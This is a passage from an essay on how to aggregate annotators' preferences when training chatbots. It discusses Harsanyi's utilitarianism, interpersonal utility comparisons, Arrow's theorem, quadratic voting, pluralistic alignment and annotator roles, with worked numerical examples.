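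Harsanyi assumes that moral judgments about gambles are consistent in the same ways. He also assumes that two gambles are morally equal if they are equally good for every individual. Now suppose that a chatbot response gives Ann a utility of *a* and Bob a utility of *b*, and compare two coin tosses:

- Heads gives Ann *a* and Bob *b*, and tails gives them both 0.
- Heads gives Ann *a* and Bob 0, and tails gives Ann 0 and Bob *b*.

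Ann's expected utility is *a*/2 either way, and Bob's is *b*/2. The two tosses are therefore morally equal. If *W* is moral value and *W*(0, 0) is 0, it follows that

*W*(*a*, *b*) = *W*(*a*, 0) + *W*(0, *b*)

When Bob gets 0 whatever happens, only Ann's interests are at stake. For her, *a* is worth the same as a chance *a* of her best outcome, so *W*(*a*, 0) is *a* times a constant. The same reasoning applies to Bob, which gives

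*W*(*a*, *b*) = *w*_Ann · *a* + *w*_Bob · *b*

Moral value is thus a weighted sum of utilities, so the size of each person's gain or loss matters as well as its direction.

The theorem doesn't fix the weights, which determine how much Ann's utility counts relative to Bob's. In a second argument, this one for equal weights, Harsanyi claimed that someone with an equal chance of becoming any member of society would rationally choose the option with the highest average utility. *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes his view that this conclusion follows without further ethical assumptions. But to make this choice, a person has to judge how good it would be to be Ann compared with being Bob.

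Critics also question what the utilities measure. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) describe the economist Amartya Sen's objection that Harsanyi's theorems have little relevance to social ethics. If Ann turns down a gamble because she dislikes risk, her utilities may reflect that dislike as well as how much she enjoys fruit. Others reject the theorem's assumptions. If Ann and Bob both want the only ticket to a concert, a coin toss seems fairer than giving it to Ann, but with equal weights and equal utilities, both options have the same total expected utility.

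### Comparing one person's utility with another's

In the earlier joke example, six people prefer a response with the joke by 0.5 and four prefer one without it by 5. The average of −1.7 assumes that everyone's preferences are on a common scale, and the economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that economics can't supply one. Earlier economists had defended progressive taxes by arguing that a dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* credits Robbins with showing that this argument compares utilities between people and so depends on an ethical judgment. If Robbins is right, the −1.7 partly reflects the developer's own view of how much each person should count.

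Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that people make such comparisons all the time. Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert might give it to the friend who would enjoy it most. To judge this, they estimate how a person with that friend's character and experience would feel. Such estimates are often wrong, especially across cultures, but Harsanyi points out that a mistaken judgment still has meaning. Dahl had also admitted that he was puzzled about how anyone could judge intensity, and the philosopher Douglas Morgan found his puzzlement "peculiar".

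Harsanyi accepts that comparisons between people have some limits. If people claim to love an obscure kind of abstract art that he doesn't enjoy, he may have no way to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. He thinks such comparisons are much easier for ordinary pleasures and misfortunes.

In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends using the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice as a common unit. This resembles Thurstone's scale, but the unit measures changes in happiness rather than differences between two texts.

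A rough comparison of people's gains and losses is sometimes enough. The four people insulted by the joke lose a total of 20 units and the other six gain a total of 3, so leaving the joke out is better unless the scale exaggerates the losses relative to the gains by a factor of more than 6.7. Sen used the term "partial comparability" for this kind of limited knowledge of how different people's gains and losses compare.

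### How comparability escapes Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow built his theory of social choice on rankings alone because he thought comparisons of utility between people had no meaning. His theorem, published in 1951, is about rules that combine everyone's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. Arrow proved that no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible set of rankings.
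- It ranks A above B if everyone does.
- It decides between A and B using only people's rankings of those two.
- It doesn't simply copy one person's ranking.

Adding up utilities satisfies all four conditions if they refer to utilities instead of rankings. Suppose three people judge three responses:

| Response | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
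| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so majority voting gives no consistent ranking. Summing utilities ranks B first, A second and C third. But if we multiply person 3's utilities by five, the sums for A, B and C become 10, 7 and 12, and C comes first. Multiplying by five changes neither person 3's ranking nor the relative strengths of their own preferences.

For this reason, measuring strength separately for each person is not enough, as Sen proved in 1970. The utilities must also be comparable between people. A 1977 paper by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, cited by Echenique and colleagues, showed how a utilitarian rule can emerge once utilities are comparable. That rule needs a common scale only for differences in utility, because adding 100 to all of person 3's utilities would raise every option's total equally. Harsanyi explains that the philosopher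 John Rawls's rule of helping the worst-off person instead requires comparable levels of utility, because applying it means identifying that person.

Arrow's theorem doesn't show that public input is useless. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) argue that which conditions to require depends on the decision. They also note that a reward model, unlike an election, has to score responses nobody has voted on.

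### Equal votes and exaggeration

Someone can accept that people's utilities can be compared and still want everyone's vote to count the same. Democracy Paradox's *Robert Dahl* (2019) quotes Dahl's later view that majority rule is justified only as a means to political equality. On this view, a vote gives a person a share of control over a common decision, and strong feelings don't entitle anyone to a larger share. Equal votes also spare people having to prove how much they care. A utilitarian can reply that adding up utilities treats people equally too, because equal benefits count the same whoever receives them.

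Elections partly reflect strength of preference, since people who care more can campaign, donate or make sure they vote. The political scientist Seth Hill, in *Response to Kirby Goidel, Nicholas T. Davis, and Keith Gaddie’s Review* (2023), argues that politicians who need a majority sometimes cater to intense minorities for this reason. Annotators can only judge the pairs a developer gives them, so a pooled vote share can leave out more information about strength than an election does.

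If strength counts, people have a reason to exaggerate it. Ray, Eliaz and Razin (2007) model a group choosing between two options, where each member can push for one or declare themselves neutral. The majority can always prevail by pushing harder. But in a large enough group, there is also an equilibrium in which the minority pushes so much harder that it more than makes up for its smaller numbers.

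Dai and Fleisig consider strategic voting less of a concern in preference training because there are many possible responses and the result is a scoring rule rather than a single winner. Their argument is plausible for paid annotators with no stake in the outcome, but less reassuring if a developer collects ratings from the public and an organised group wants to change how a chatbot answers questions about one topic.

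### Quadratic voting

The economists Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl developed quadratic voting, in which people show how strongly they care by buying votes with credits. Buying *n* votes costs *n*² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and five cost 25. Because each extra vote costs more than the last, people stop buying when the next vote is no longer worth its price. If everyone thinks a vote has the same small chance of changing the result, someone who cares ten times as much as another person buys ten times as many votes.

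For the joke, suppose each person buys as many votes as their difference in utility. The six people who enjoy it buy half a vote for 0.25 credits each, and the four who find it insulting buy five votes for 25 credits each. The joke loses 20 votes to 3. In the technical term example, the explanation wins 30 votes to 2. Both results agree with average utility.

The rising price also discourages people from spending all their credits on one pair. Suppose an annotator has 100 credits and cares about two pairs, with strengths of 4 and 3. The best choice is to buy eight votes on the first pair and six on the second, which costs 64 + 36 = 100 credits. If every vote cost one credit, the best choice would be to spend all 100 on the first pair.

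Quadratic voting shares the drawbacks of the payments and fixed budgets described earlier. Using real money favours the rich, and equal budgets can't show whether one person cares more than another. Groups can also cheat by spreading their votes. One person needs 100 credits to cast ten votes, but ten people can cast one vote each for 1 credit apiece, so a person with ten fake accounts saves 90 credits. Annotators who will never use the chatbot may also have little reason to spend their credits carefully.

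A defender can answer that fake accounts would corrupt an ordinary vote too. Giving everyone an equal budget is also no worse a way to compare people than giving everyone an equal vote, and it lets a minority concentrate its influence on the questions that matter most to it.

### When the vote share is the right target

The dispute is hardest to settle when everyone must receive the same response. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways for a model to reflect a range of views, which use a vote share differently:

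| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | What a 60/40 vote tells the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all the reasonable answers | Both answers may have enough support to include |
| Steerable | Answers from a chosen perspective | The vote may mix perspectives that need separate training |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a population would | The model should give answer A 60% of the time |

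Under distributional pluralism, the vote share is the right target. If 60% of people would answer A and 40% would answer B, the model should produce A with probability 0.6, which also minimizes soft cross-entropy. How strongly people feel is irrelevant, because the aim is to reproduce how many people give each answer. Adjusting the label for strength would make the model less accurate.

This works only if each person votes for the answer they would give, but annotators may prefer a well-written response they disagree with. If there are more than two answers, votes on pairs aren't enough to reproduce people's first choices, so a developer has to ask for those choices. In the earlier example of users who like either short or long answers, every pair splits evenly, but nobody's first choice is the medium answer.

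Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism for uses such as simulating a population or testing a survey, but warn that its randomness makes it unsuitable where a model's behaviour must be tightly controlled. Distributional pluralism also doesn't maximise average utility. If a chatbot included the joke 60% of the time, the average loss would be 0.6 × 1.7 = 1.02, compared with none if it always left the joke out.

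Alignment training seems to have made older models worse at matching the distribution of public opinion. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to an international opinion survey with those of US respondents, measuring the difference as a distance that is 0 when the distributions are identical. After alignment training, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for Meta's Llama 2 13B, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3. These comparisons don't separate the effect of preference labels from that of other training.

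Overton pluralism can sometimes avoid choosing between camps. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives in its answers. This works better for a question about assisted dying than for a disagreement over a joke, because a response must either include the joke or leave it out. It can also create false balance if the developer treats a poorly supported view as reasonable. Steerable pluralism avoids the choice by giving people different responses, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists personalised reward models among its methods.

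If one response must serve everyone, Sorensen and colleagues suggest modelling each member of a "jury" and combining their utilities with an explicit formula:

*w* = [(*u*₁^(1−α) + … + *u*_n^(1−α))/*n*]^(1/(1−α))

An α of 0 gives average utility, and a higher α gives more weight to the worst-off people. When α is 1, the geometric mean replaces the formula. Suppose response A gives nine people a utility of 10 and one person a utility of 1, while response B gives everyone 5. A scores 9.1 when α is 0, 7.9 when it is 1, 5.3 when it is 2 and 3.0 when it is 3. B always scores 5, so it scores higher than A once α exceeds about 2.1. The developer has to choose α as well as a common scale. Sorensen and colleagues warn that majority rules can oppress minorities and that utilitarian rules can give fanatics too much influence.

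### What annotators are there to do

The meaning of a vote also depends on why the developer asked for it. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the developer's judgment to new cases, providing evidence, and exercising authority on behalf of the public. Evidence can be about a fact or about what a community thinks. The table's last column adds what each role implies for strength of preference.

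| Role | What the annotator judges | What a 60/40 vote means | Whose strength matters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which response the developer would prefer | Some annotators misjudged the developer | The developer's |
| Evidence about a fact | Which response is correct | Some annotators are wrong | Nobody's, although confidence may help |
| Evidence about a community | What people like or accept | An estimate of how opinion divides | The community's, if the goal is its welfare |
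| Authority | What the chatbot should do | A majority in a binding decision | The voters', if the voting rule allows it |

Coyne thinks a single yes-or-no result is usually enough for extension and for facts, but recommends the vote share for community preferences. For authority, choosing between the two requires a further argument about fairness, which could start from majority rule. People who lose a vote may have reason to accept the result if they can expect to win other votes, but a group that shares an unusual taste might lose on every prompt.

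Coyne argues that a group of annotators, such as ten contractors, has authority only if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. Ouyang and colleagues didn't claim such authority for their annotators. They said they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they screened annotators for agreement with them. Under that approach, a dissenting view, however strongly held, is a mistake about what the researchers wanted.

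In practice, the roles often get mixed. Ouyang and colleagues instructed annotators to make sure that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" but, as Coyne points out, left unclear whose standards to apply. If six annotators follow their own taste and four try to follow company policy, their vote measures neither taste nor compliance with the policy. Coyne recommends annotating different kinds of question separately. Someone must then decide how much each kind counts, and Coyne accepts that this decision raises the same question about roles.

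### Emoji and diet plans

Suppose 90 out of 100 users slightly prefer answers with emoji, by 0.2 units of utility. The other ten use screen readers, which read the name of every emoji aloud, and prefer plain text by 3 units. Emoji get 90% of the votes, but plain text has the higher average utility, by (10 × 3 − 90 × 0.2)/100 = 0.12 units. This result is fragile, because it reverses if the scale overstates the ten users' preference by a factor of more than about 1.7.

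Coyne would generally leave matters of style to the developer, who owns the product and has no duty to consult others about its tone. But a developer who has never used a screen reader may not know about the problem, so it still makes sense to collect evidence from users. A defender of equal votes can reply that the stakes are low and that the ten users could turn emoji off. A setting would serve both groups better than either uniform answer, but the utilitarian can respond that the default still matters because many people never change their settings.

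The stakes are higher in the safety case, where a user asks how to lose weight quickly. Response A sets strict daily calorie limits, while response B gives general advice and describes the warning signs of an eating disorder. Suppose A is more useful than B by 0.5 for 98 out of 100 users, but would seriously harm the other two, who are vulnerable to eating disorders, and so is worse by 100 for each of them. Average utility favours B by (200 − 49)/100 = 1.51, and B stays ahead unless the scale exaggerates the harm more than fourfold. The harm is also the kind of ordinary misfortune that Harsanyi thought people could compare.

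A vote is unlikely to reveal the danger. A random panel of ten would include neither kind of vulnerable user 82% of the time, and A's label would then be 1.0 if everyone on the panel voted for it. Asking annotators how strong their preferences are might not help either, because someone with an eating disorder may badly want the strict limits. The developer needs clinicians' evidence about harm rather than a more precise measure of what annotators want.

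Supporters of equal votes can try to prevent the harm by asking a representative panel to set general rules in advance. Its members may choose to protect vulnerable users because they or their families could one day be vulnerable too. This gives the public control without a separate vote on every response.

Counting strength of preference doesn't always protect a minority. If only one user in 1,000 were vulnerable, the others' combined benefit of 499.5 would outweigh the harm of 100, and average utility would favour the strict plan. Someone who thinks nobody should suffer serious harm for other people's convenience would reject the plan regardless of the total. A utilitarian can reply that we accept small risks for modest benefits when we allow people to drive, and that a chatbot avoiding every such risk could hardly discuss health.

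People can also have strong preferences for dangerous answers. Someone who desperately wants help tracking a former partner's phone might offer more for the answer than many users would pay for better recipes. Harsanyi wanted to exclude malicious preferences from the sum, but a developer can't identify them by measuring their strength.
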